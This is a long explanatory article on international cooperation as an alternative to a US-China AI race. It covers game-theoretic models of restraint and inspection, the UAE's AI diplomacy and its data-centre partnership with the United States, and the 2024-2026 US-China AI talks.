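# International cooperation on AI as an alternative to a race between states

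## What a race between states is and what cooperation would change

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers everything governments do together about the technology, from holding talks to accepting limits on what they may build. Governments have described AI in ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, agreeing that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and should be addressed through cooperation. In 2025 the White House published its AI plan, titled "Winning the Race".

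A race between states is a competition in which each government speeds up AI development because it fears that another will get ahead. Without that fear, two countries might still invest heavily in AI because they expect to get richer from it, but neither would change course if the other stopped. In a race, each would at least consider slowing down if it were sure the other would too.

Political scientists call the problem behind such a race the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. The standard treatment, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain wanted enough ships to keep its sea lanes open, but a fleet able to do that could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade, so Germany had reason to worry even if Britain had no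 intention of attacking. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, points out that states threaten each other by accident most easily when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. AI fits this pattern rather well, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a government patch its own networks or break into someone else's.

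### Who is ahead

The United States leads in AI and China is second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that American developers have built all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The most recent estimates, in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, put China about six and a half months behind and give the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

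Other measures give a different impression. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 points on an index combining many tests, while the best Chinese model scored 47. A lead in points doesn't measure the same thing as a lead in months, and it depends heavily on which tests the index includes.

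The United States and China matter most because an agreement between them would cover the whole frontier, while an agreement without either one would leave a leading developer free to continue. The perceived size of the gap between them also matters more than its actual size. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely, and got no clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. The United States faces a security dilemma, because the steps that would make Washington comfortable, such as tighter export controls on chips, give China every reason to respond.

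### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers acts of very different weight. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, separate coordination, in which parties acknowledge common views or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. A finer scale runs by what a state gives up:

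- Talking. Officials meet, explain their worries and perhaps sign a declaration. This costs time and some criticism at home, and every programme carries on as before.
- Sharing information. One government tells another something it could have kept to itself, such as news of an accident or a method of testing. The price is whatever else the rival learns from it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets.
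- Joint research. Scientists from both sides work on one problem with common data, code or equipment. Here Bucknall and colleagues see several dangers: safety research can make models more capable as well as safer, the rival may gain more from it, secrets may leak, and someone may plant a hidden weakness in what the partners build.
- Limits on use. A state keeps the technology and renounces some application of it, for example letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It loses a military option, which is cheap if it never wanted the option.
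- Limits on development. A state slows or stops the building of more capable systems. It now puts its place in the race at stake, and a breach that the other side fails to notice could hurt it badly.

The order is only rough, since telling a rival about a serious flaw in one's own systems may well be a bigger sacrifice than banning a weapon that no military wants. Still, states have almost nothing to gain by cheating on a conversation, and the temptation to cheat grows further down the list.

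### Two games with one set of numbers

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, and each outcome is scored by how good it is for the state in question. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because both have spent heavily, run the risks and ended up level. A state that restrains while its rival races gets 0. The score for the state that races in that case is not yet set, and it determines whether a state gains by racing against a rival that restrains.

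| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a stag hunt | 2 |

If racing alone gives 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Racing gives 5 rather than 4 against a rival that holds back, and 2 rather than 0 against a rival that races. So both race and end up with 2 each. More trust would not help, because a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

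Now suppose racing alone is worth 3, perhaps because the winner fears losing control of a system it built in a hurry. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but are tempted to leave when a rabbit runs past. Let *q* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*q* ≥ *q* + 2, or *q* ≥ 2/3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in this game. Two governments that would both much prefer mutual restraint can therefore keep racing if each thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to restrain.

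The threshold rises as the consequences of being left behind get worse, and Jervis considered those consequences the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If a state that restrains alone scores 1 instead of 0, a 50 percent chance that the other will also restrain is enough. If it scores −10, it needs to be about 92 percent sure. Jervis's example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could wait to see what an aggressor was up to because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong powers on every side and couldn't wait.

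The American position may be closer to Britain's than Washington assumes. Chinese laboratories learn much from American ones, by copying methods that have already worked and by training on the output of American models, so a pause in the United States would slow them as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. In a scenario in the economist Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The 12 months is not a measurement, but it is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate that followers would progress more slowly without a leader to learn from.

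People in these games do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Which game AI resembles

The common argument for racing is that if we don't build it, they will. This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, as the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains before disputing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone to work on safety therefore loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows mostly because the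 formula has no term for catastrophe. A government that thought only about its relative position would behave this way, but it is disputed whether real governments do.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) take the other side in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly everything, carries a real chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown, then both the United States and China prefer that nobody builds it. That makes the race a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". In their worked example, the American government considers a loss of control exactly as bad as a decisive Chinese military advantage. A government that feared a Chinese advantage far more than a loss of control would need much more confidence that China would hold back before it did so itself.

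Abraham and colleagues show that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the harm from the added danger. AGI could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, the first country to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each has an even chance of being first if they move at the same speed, but a country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, each country loses *c* because of the added danger. Before subtracting *c*, accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, which makes this gain 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 2. If *c* is greater than 2, careful development by both countries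 is stable.

In that model, however, both countries can still end up accelerating, however great the danger. Once one accelerates, the harm falls on both anyway, so the other may as well accelerate too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result because it assumes that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner raced. By its formulas, two equal rivals competing for a winner-takes-all prize both race if a catastrophe seems less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause. Above that, each would pause even if the other did not. With more uncertainty about the technology, the two thresholds drop to roughly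 0.8 and 2.2.

Whether fear of disaster can stop a race depends largely on whether holding back makes a country safer when its rival presses on. If one reckless developer anywhere is enough to cause a disaster, fear alone will not stop a race that is already running and can only make both sides want a way out.

### Playing more than once

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can have more reason to cooperate if they will meet again. Suppose both states begin by restraining, choose again each round, and will race for good once they catch the other cheating, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the present one, from 0 if it does not care about the future to 1 if it cares about both equally. Lasting restraint is worth 4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² and so on, or 4/(1 − *w*). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round,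 or 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3, which is a fairly low threshold.

Cooperation requires a higher weight *w* if cheating takes time to discover. A state that can race unnoticed for two rounds collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. *w*² must then be at least 1/3, so *w* must be at least about 0.58. With four unnoticed rounds, the minimum rises to about 0.76.

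The number of rounds matters too. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to show restraint in it, so neither has a reason to show restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. Open-ended dealings avoid this problem. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AI may have a last round, since the arrival of AGI would end the game. If each round has a 50% chance of bringing AGI, then, leaving aside the prize at the end, no government can give the next round more than half the weight of the current one. That is enough to sustain restraint if each side detects cheating immediately, but not if detection takes two rounds.

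Two economic models from 2026 cover detection in more detail. In one of them, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can either develop AI no faster than safety knowledge advances or sprint ahead of it. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats builds a lasting lead before the other can respond. Restraint never holds when the danger is low, and at intermediate levels it holds only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is great enough, restraint holds however long the delay, because sprinting is too risky to be worthwhile even for a firm that nobody is watching.

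Gan models a pause between two countries that have to pay for inspections. The example's scores are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival does not respond, 1 if both race openly, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret advance in time to deter it, because a cheat who is caught drops from 3.2 to 1. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat can catch up faster the later it starts. A follower would need 12 months if it began on the first day, but under six after two years of honest restraint. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent and more expensive. In the example, the pause is meant to last 36 months, but inspections cost more than it is worth after about 19. At half the price, they are worth paying for until nearly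 month 32, when too little time is left for a cheat to catch up before the pause ends. Gan made up the national values behind these dates for illustration, so the dates are weak evidence about a real pause. It is more believable that inspections become harder to sustain over time, and that two countries able to police a pause in its first year may be unable to in its third.

### The conditions for restraint

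Five conditions come out of this arithmetic, and one can look for each of them in an actual agreement.

| Condition | Effect in the games | Sign of it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Lowers the value of racing, and can turn 5 into 3 | Both governments fear the same harm and act on it at home |
| Confidence in the other side | Lifts the chance of restraint above 2/3 | Earlier promises kept, and open about programmes |
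| Quick detection | Keeps the needed weight near 1/3 instead of 0.58 or more | Someone can check, and soon enough for a response |
| A long future | Raises the weight on the next round | Regular dealings, and no belief that the race is about to end |
| Small gains from cheating | Brings 5 closer to 4 | An advantage that is brief, or that the rival can soon match |

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger makes up for slow detection, and a small prize for cheating makes up for a short future. Conversely, a larger prize requires more weight on the future. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 5, the weight on the next round would have to reach 2/3 even with instant detection. A government that believes AGI is near and that the first to build it will dominate everyone else fails both of the last two conditions, and it will probably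 doubt the second.

### What the games leave out

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* objects that both games usually do a poor job of explaining what they are meant to explain, how governments without aggressive aims end up in conflict. When applied to AI, the games most obviously leave out companies. Private firms build the frontier models in the United States, and a president who promised restraint would have to make them comply. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, distinguishes races between companies, races between state-backed companies, and races directly between states. When companies race each other, a government can end up in a race it did not choose.

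Domestic politics is missing as well. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also wants to win the next election, and may make a short-term decision that harms the country's long-term interest. Jervis had argued earlier that leaders who sincerely want the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. A rival therefore has to judge the next government as well as the present one, which shortens the period that both states can count on.

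The table also treats the two states as equals. In one of the situations that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leading state is frightened enough to pause and confident enough of winning to risk it, while the state behind races because it sees its one chance to overtake. The table has only two players, but Roussel and colleagues expect, based on an earlier model of developers who cut safety to win, that more competitors would leave less room for a pause. Most governments, though, are not competing to build the best model. They supply money, energy, sites for data centres or a place to meet, and they have to accept the consequences of what the two leading states decide.

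## The United Arab Emirates: a call for cooperation from a country allied with one side

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is one of these governments. The Gulf federation wants to make its economy less dependent on oil, and in 2017 it appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI. He has since repeatedly urged the great powers to talk to each other about AI, while the UAE has tied its own AI industry to one of them.

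### What Al Olama has asked for

In November 2019 Al Olama told executives in Dubai that "whoever is going to lead in the Artificial Intelligence race will lead the future". According to IMD's *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future, UAE minister says* (2019), he explained the UAE's hurry by saying that the Middle East led the world from 813 to 1455, then banned Gutenberg's printing press for fear of fake copies of religious texts, and is still suffering for it. The UAE aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2031. IMD, the business school behind the event, adds that he wanted countries to work together on using AI responsibly, but doesn't quote him on this. At this point he accepted that there was a race and wanted his country to do well in it.

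In November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, he argued in an interview for Al-Monitor's *AI played 'big role' in approach to pandemic* that the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, would benefit from a "constant dialogue" on the technology.

In May 2023 he went much further and called for a worldwide coalition to monitor AI as the world monitors uranium, Warner reports in *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence*. He said that if a country starts enriching uranium to weapons grade, the world knows whether or not the country discloses it, and that there should be "the same level of oversight on AI". The comparison assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous AI work about as well as they detect enrichment, which is far from certain. His reason for wanting oversight is easier to accept. He said that even if the UAE had the best safeguards on Earth,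 an AI system that went wrong in China, the United States or Britain would still harm Emiratis, because countries are so closely connected.

In an interview with TIME later that year, he said that the UAE "cannot compete with China and the U.S." and doubted that it would ever want to. He saw its job as enabling all the players. He had at first believed that the UAE could manage AI alone, but was now certain that nobody could govern it "on an island". He called for a treaty that included everyone, and for a body similar to the UN through which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would establish what the most advanced systems can do. But he thought it healthy that the European Union, China and the United States regulated AI differently, since nobody would get it right the first time and others could copy whatever worked.

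In April 2024 Al Olama spoke at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in the same week that Microsoft announced a large investment in the Emirati AI company G42. He resisted the idea that the UAE was siding with the United States against China. He said the future of AI could not be a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that "any party being excluded from a global conversation is negative". He pointed out that even Cold War adversaries had talked about what they should and should not do.

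The UAE cabinet turned these themes into official policy in October 2024. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024), the government will take part in international forums, support alliances to govern and secure AI, and encourage joint research. It will also argue for checkpoints inside AI tools that governments could use to enforce ethical standards. Its most demanding commitment is to support international rules that hold countries accountable for developing AI that could cause harm or destabilisation, and such rules would bind the United States as much as China.

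In July 2026 Al Olama told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that AI had to be open to "the many ... not just the few" to avoid becoming tyrannical (The National, 2026). He wanted an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape AI's future. At a meeting in Dubai in October, also covered by The National, he said the United States, Russia and China urgently needed to agree on whether to use AI in deploying autonomous weapons. He complained that none of the discussions the UAE had joined at the G7, the G20 and the UN General Assembly had led to conclusive global action on safeguards.

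Al Olama's requests have risen and fallen in ambition. He asked for conversation in 2021, for monitoring and a treaty in 2023, for conversation again in 2024, and for a limit on one military use in 2026. Monitoring on the nuclear model is the most demanding of these, and it is hard to reconcile with his speech in Geneva. *On behalf of the UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates*, the official account published by Zawya, reports that he called there for a shift from regulating the technology to governing its impact and outcomes. Nuclear inspectors instead look for enriched uranium, because waiting for the outcome would be too late.

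### What the UAE has done

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies said the deal was backed by security assurances to the US and UAE governments, according to TRT World's *UAE, US to seal more deals in artificial intelligence*. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Harris (2024), in *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI*, cites American press reports that G42 agreed to drop its Chinese partnerships after talks between Washington and Abu Dhabi.

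Al Olama's description of the UAE's position changed within weeks. In May 2024 he told Reuters that "government-to-government the UAE is a neutral country" and would let the whole world do business there. In June he told Harris to expect "complete alignment" with the United States on AI. He said the UAE had to be "selective" about its partners, and that the two governments would discuss which dealings with other countries Washington was comfortable with. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a country can be neutral in its diplomacy and aligned in its technology, but a government that gives one power a say over its AI partners is no longer neutral about AI.

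Access to AI chips probably explains much of the change. Al Olama spoke amid reports that the United States was slowing exports of these chips to the region, and he told Harris that the UAE would love not to be "put in a bucket with other countries". Export controls, which require a licence to sell the chips abroad, gave Washington bargaining power.

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its first project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, led by G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources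 say*. On 28 May 2025, the day the UAE's ambassador in Washington published a statement on the partnership, Schwartz (2025), in *‘Boil the ocean’ vs. ‘fry the fish’*, still described the UAE as neutral between the superpowers and likely to profit from its neutrality.

Unlike Al Olama's global proposals, the partnership includes a way to check compliance. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) explains that approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology must follow physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight from both governments. This is a useful precedent because it shows that a sovereign state will accept outside checks on its data centres if it gets something valuable in return. As Al Otaiba describes them, though, the checks exist to stop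 anyone diverting the chips or using them without permission. Limiting what a company may train on those chips would require a different agreement that would be much harder to reach. The checks also serve one side of the race, since Washington wants them in large part to keep the chips out of Chinese hands.

American officials have been open about this. At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks praised the collaboration and said it would help the United States win (Combs, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*, 2026). Al Olama has described a similar aim for the UAE, saying in September 2026 that it was fixated on having an advantage over others in its access to technology (Khaleej Times, *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits*, 2026). Six weeks later, Abu Dhabi organisations signed four more agreements with OpenAI, covering the emirate's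 government, its oil company ADNOC, the state investor Mubadala, and wider adoption of AI across the country (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman*, 2026).

The UAE's closeness to the United States has made its data centres a target for Iran, a risk that nobody publicised in 2025. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Tehran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first phase of the new campus, as a possible target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. The authorities were also considering air defences and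 putting some facilities underground, as The Straits Times reported. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. In Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026), Al Olama said that the conflict "made us plan differently" and that the country was doubling down on building.

### Al Bannai's case for testing

Another senior official in Abu Dhabi, Faisal Al Bannai, has little hope of restraint. He advises the UAE's president and is secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the state body responsible for the Falcon AI models. "Nobody is going to slow down," he said at a conference in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He said that everyone was pushing ahead as fast as they could, and that no other government would join one that chose to wait.

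He proposed that governments and independent bodies test frontier models as they become more capable, because the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe. He wanted common benchmarks, and safety standards that change along with the technology. He also wanted scrutiny to depend on how a model is used, with more for one that runs traffic or makes decisions in a hospital than for one that drafts email. His council's research institute is developing AgentGuard, a layer of filters and "circuit breakers" meant to stop AI agents from taking actions they should not take. He admitted that it would miss some cases but thought it better than nothing.

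If every government believes, as Al Bannai does, that nobody will slow down, then nobody will, even in a stag hunt, because none of them will be confident enough of a rival's restraint to hold back. Testing doesn't require that confidence. A hospital benefits from knowing how a model fails whether or not anyone in California or Hangzhou slows down. But the race continues, because testing can keep a faulty product out of a hospital but does very little to stop a developer from training a more dangerous system the following month.

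Testers also need access to the models. Al Bannai warned that a country that cannot control a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is "hostage to someone else giving you a black box". But he also said that the UAE uses the best closed models from abroad while building open ones. ADNOC's new agreement relies on OpenAI's models. The UAE can make independent testing a condition of purchase, but it can't make an American developer open a model that the developer has decided to keep to itself or hasn't released.

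The testers' independence is also in question. At the same conference, the CNN presenter Becky Anderson asked Al Bannai about checks and balances in a country where the government is investor, regulator, customer and builder. He acknowledged the tension but rejected the idea of waiting for a perfect formula. His answer is an argument for moving quickly, but it gives people outside the UAE no reason to trust an Emirati verdict on a system that Emirati state funds have paid for.

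Al Bannai and Al Olama disagree less than their wording suggests, because a ban on letting AI launch weapons would limit only one use of AI and every developer could keep building at full speed. The larger conflict is between building at full speed and Al Olama's 2023 comparison to uranium enrichment, since a country caught enriching uranium to weapons grade is supposed to stop.

### Why the UAE asks for cooperation

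Al Olama may be sincere in calling for cooperation. He asked for dialogue between Washington and Beijing in 2021, before most governments paid attention to AI, and his argument that harm crosses borders is a good one for any small country. In October 2026 he named the United States, Russia and China as powers that still had to agree on autonomous weapons, which is unlikely to have pleased Washington. He is also only one minister, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the company at the centre of the American alliance, so Al Olama could sincerely want a global treaty and have a limited say over the campus.

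But much of what he tells audiences at home suggests the opposite. In April 2025, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*, he described the UAE's approach as acceleration and dismissed the debate between regulation and innovation. In September 2026 he thought that too much talk of regulation could obscure the benefits of AI. That November, another Emirati minister, Noura Al Kaabi, spoke about languages, heritage, education and the Falcon models at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). A government that feared a catastrophe would probably have chosen different themes.

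National interest explains more of his wording. A middle power that trades with both sides loses when they force it to choose. The UAE had to choose, and gave up Chinese AI partners for American chips. It still has good reason to want better relations between the United States and China, which might let it recover the Chinese business without losing the chips. That fits his insistence on including every party and the timing of his "zero-sum" remark, which he made the week of the Microsoft deal. It fits the uranium proposal less well, because inspectors with real powers would have to visit Emirati data centres too.

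The third possibility is that cooperation is good business for a country that wants to be a host and investor. Dialogue brings companies and ministers to Dubai even if it produces no agreement. The government is fairly open about this interest. The UAE Government's 2024 policy lists among its objectives strengthening the country's position as a global leader in AI and using international cooperation to make it a hub for innovation. Al Olama told TIME that he wanted the UAE to be the first country people think of when they look for a regulated place to deploy AI.

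These motives can coexist, and the UAE's behaviour so far does not show which matter most. On balance, the UAE's interests as a middle power best explain what Al Olama says, and its wish to be a hub best explains what it does. Conviction is also possible, but the UAE has not yet had to give anything up for it. One test would be whether it opened the Abu Dhabi campus to inspectors from a body that included China. Washington would almost certainly object, which suggests how much the alliance limits the UAE's ability to act as a go-between.

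### What a middle state can offer

Such a country can most easily provide a place to meet. In February 2026 the UAE secured a role in the next two AI summits in the series that began at Bletchley. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host in 2027, with the UAE as a partner and as host in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. The UAE's state news agency, WAM, uses the grander word "co-chair" for the country's part in Geneva. Its report of 20 February mistakenly named the other co-chair as "Swaziland" (WAM, 2026), but *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (WAM, 2026) correctly named Switzerland a day later. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's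 *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.

The UAE can bring Americans and Chinese together to talk. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026, Al Olama moderated a conversation between Joseph Tsai, the chairman of China's Alibaba, and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya. Going by WAM's *Global tech leaders debate trajectory of Artificial Intelligence at World Governments Summit* (2026), they discussed open-source models, national control of data and whether AI is a bubble, and agreed on nearly everything. Two businessmen with compatible interests are much easier to host than two governments bargaining over what to give up. A host can shape the agenda and keep people talking when relations are bad, but the governments themselves have to make the concessions.

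The UAE's next asset is its money. Emirati institutions plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, in much more than AI, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf meets officials from US Department of State* (2026). An investor on that scale could in principle insist on safety conditions, but the UAE has used its money to obtain chips, and it would risk losing them if it made trouble for the companies that supply them.

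Energy may matter more, because data centres need enormous amounts of it and many countries struggle to provide it quickly. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Construction has been fast. About 12 months after the announcement, builders had enclosed two buildings of 100 megawatts each, an executive of the data-centre company Khazna said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). These two buildings make up the 200 megawatts due in 2026, or 4 percent of the planned total. Building the rest depends on continued American approval and a region stable enough for construction.

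The UAE's remaining contribution is testing, where its small size is less of a handicap. It can try out AI in its own public services and publish what goes wrong. Al Olama told the UN that the country would bring AI agents into half of government operations within two years. In October 2026 he described a federal "control tower" to which every government AI agent must connect, so that officials can oversee them all. Few countries will have as much early evidence of how such agents fail. If the UAE shared this evidence with both Washington and Beijing, neither would have to concede anything to the other to get it.

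A middle state can help meet two of the conditions for restraint. It can build confidence by giving rivals a place to deal with each other, and it can aid detection by testing models and admitting inspectors to data centres on its territory. It can't make an American or Chinese government value winning less. The campus may even make restraint less likely, since more computing power for American companies gives China another reason to hurry.

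The UAE also would not slow the leaders much by withdrawing what it offers. TRT World noted in 2024 that neighbouring Saudi Arabia was already pitching itself as a hub for AI outside the United States, and a company turned away from Abu Dhabi could take its chips there. A host country's refusal would have much effect only if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on a limit and needed other countries to help enforce it.

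## The talks between the American and Chinese governments

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a limit of that kind. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel through which either government can promptly warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Talking and sharing information are among the less demanding forms of cooperation.

### Geneva in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting concentrated on military uses of AI. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

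The governments also wanted different things. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the American side as treating the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China treated them more like its earlier climate talks with the United States, as one of the main parts of the whole relationship. Its science ministry, economic planners and internet regulator had only supporting roles. A government that sees a dialogue this way may also suspend it to protest about something else. China suspended climate and military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

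The two sides issued no joint statement in Geneva and held no second round, although Biden and Xi agreed six months later that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found the team's view "far more laissez-faire". The change of government was probably the main reason the talks stopped, since mismatched delegations are easy to fix at a second meeting if both sides want one.

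### Beijing and the proposed protocol

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that this alarmed officials in both capitals, who quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing that May.

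On 14 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to a blog post, Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). Beijing confirmed a few days later that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. The White House gave AI less prominence. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and farm purchases among the American results of the summit, but nothing on AI.

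Keeping powerful models away from criminals seems the easiest goal for rivals to agree on, because neither of them is the target, but it would affect their companies differently. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, while many of the best Chinese models have weights that anyone can download, including criminals. A strict protocol would therefore require American companies to improve their security and Chinese companies to give up releasing weights openly, which has won them customers around the world. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues that the two governments have to settle, along with China's access to American models and how the talks relate to chip controls.

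Bessent's explanation for the talks also makes them look fragile. He told CNBC that they were possible because the United States was ahead and that he didn't think they would happen if China led. He planned to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, the talks depend on a gap that China is working hard to close. A Chinese official who believed him might prefer to wait and negotiate from a stronger position. A more encouraging reading is that Washington is comfortable talking even with a lead it considers too small to let it slow down.

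### Washington and the dialogue with two names

In early September, Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the coming talks would be the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. They took place alongside trade negotiations. China's vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the trade consultations and adds one sentence on AI, without details.

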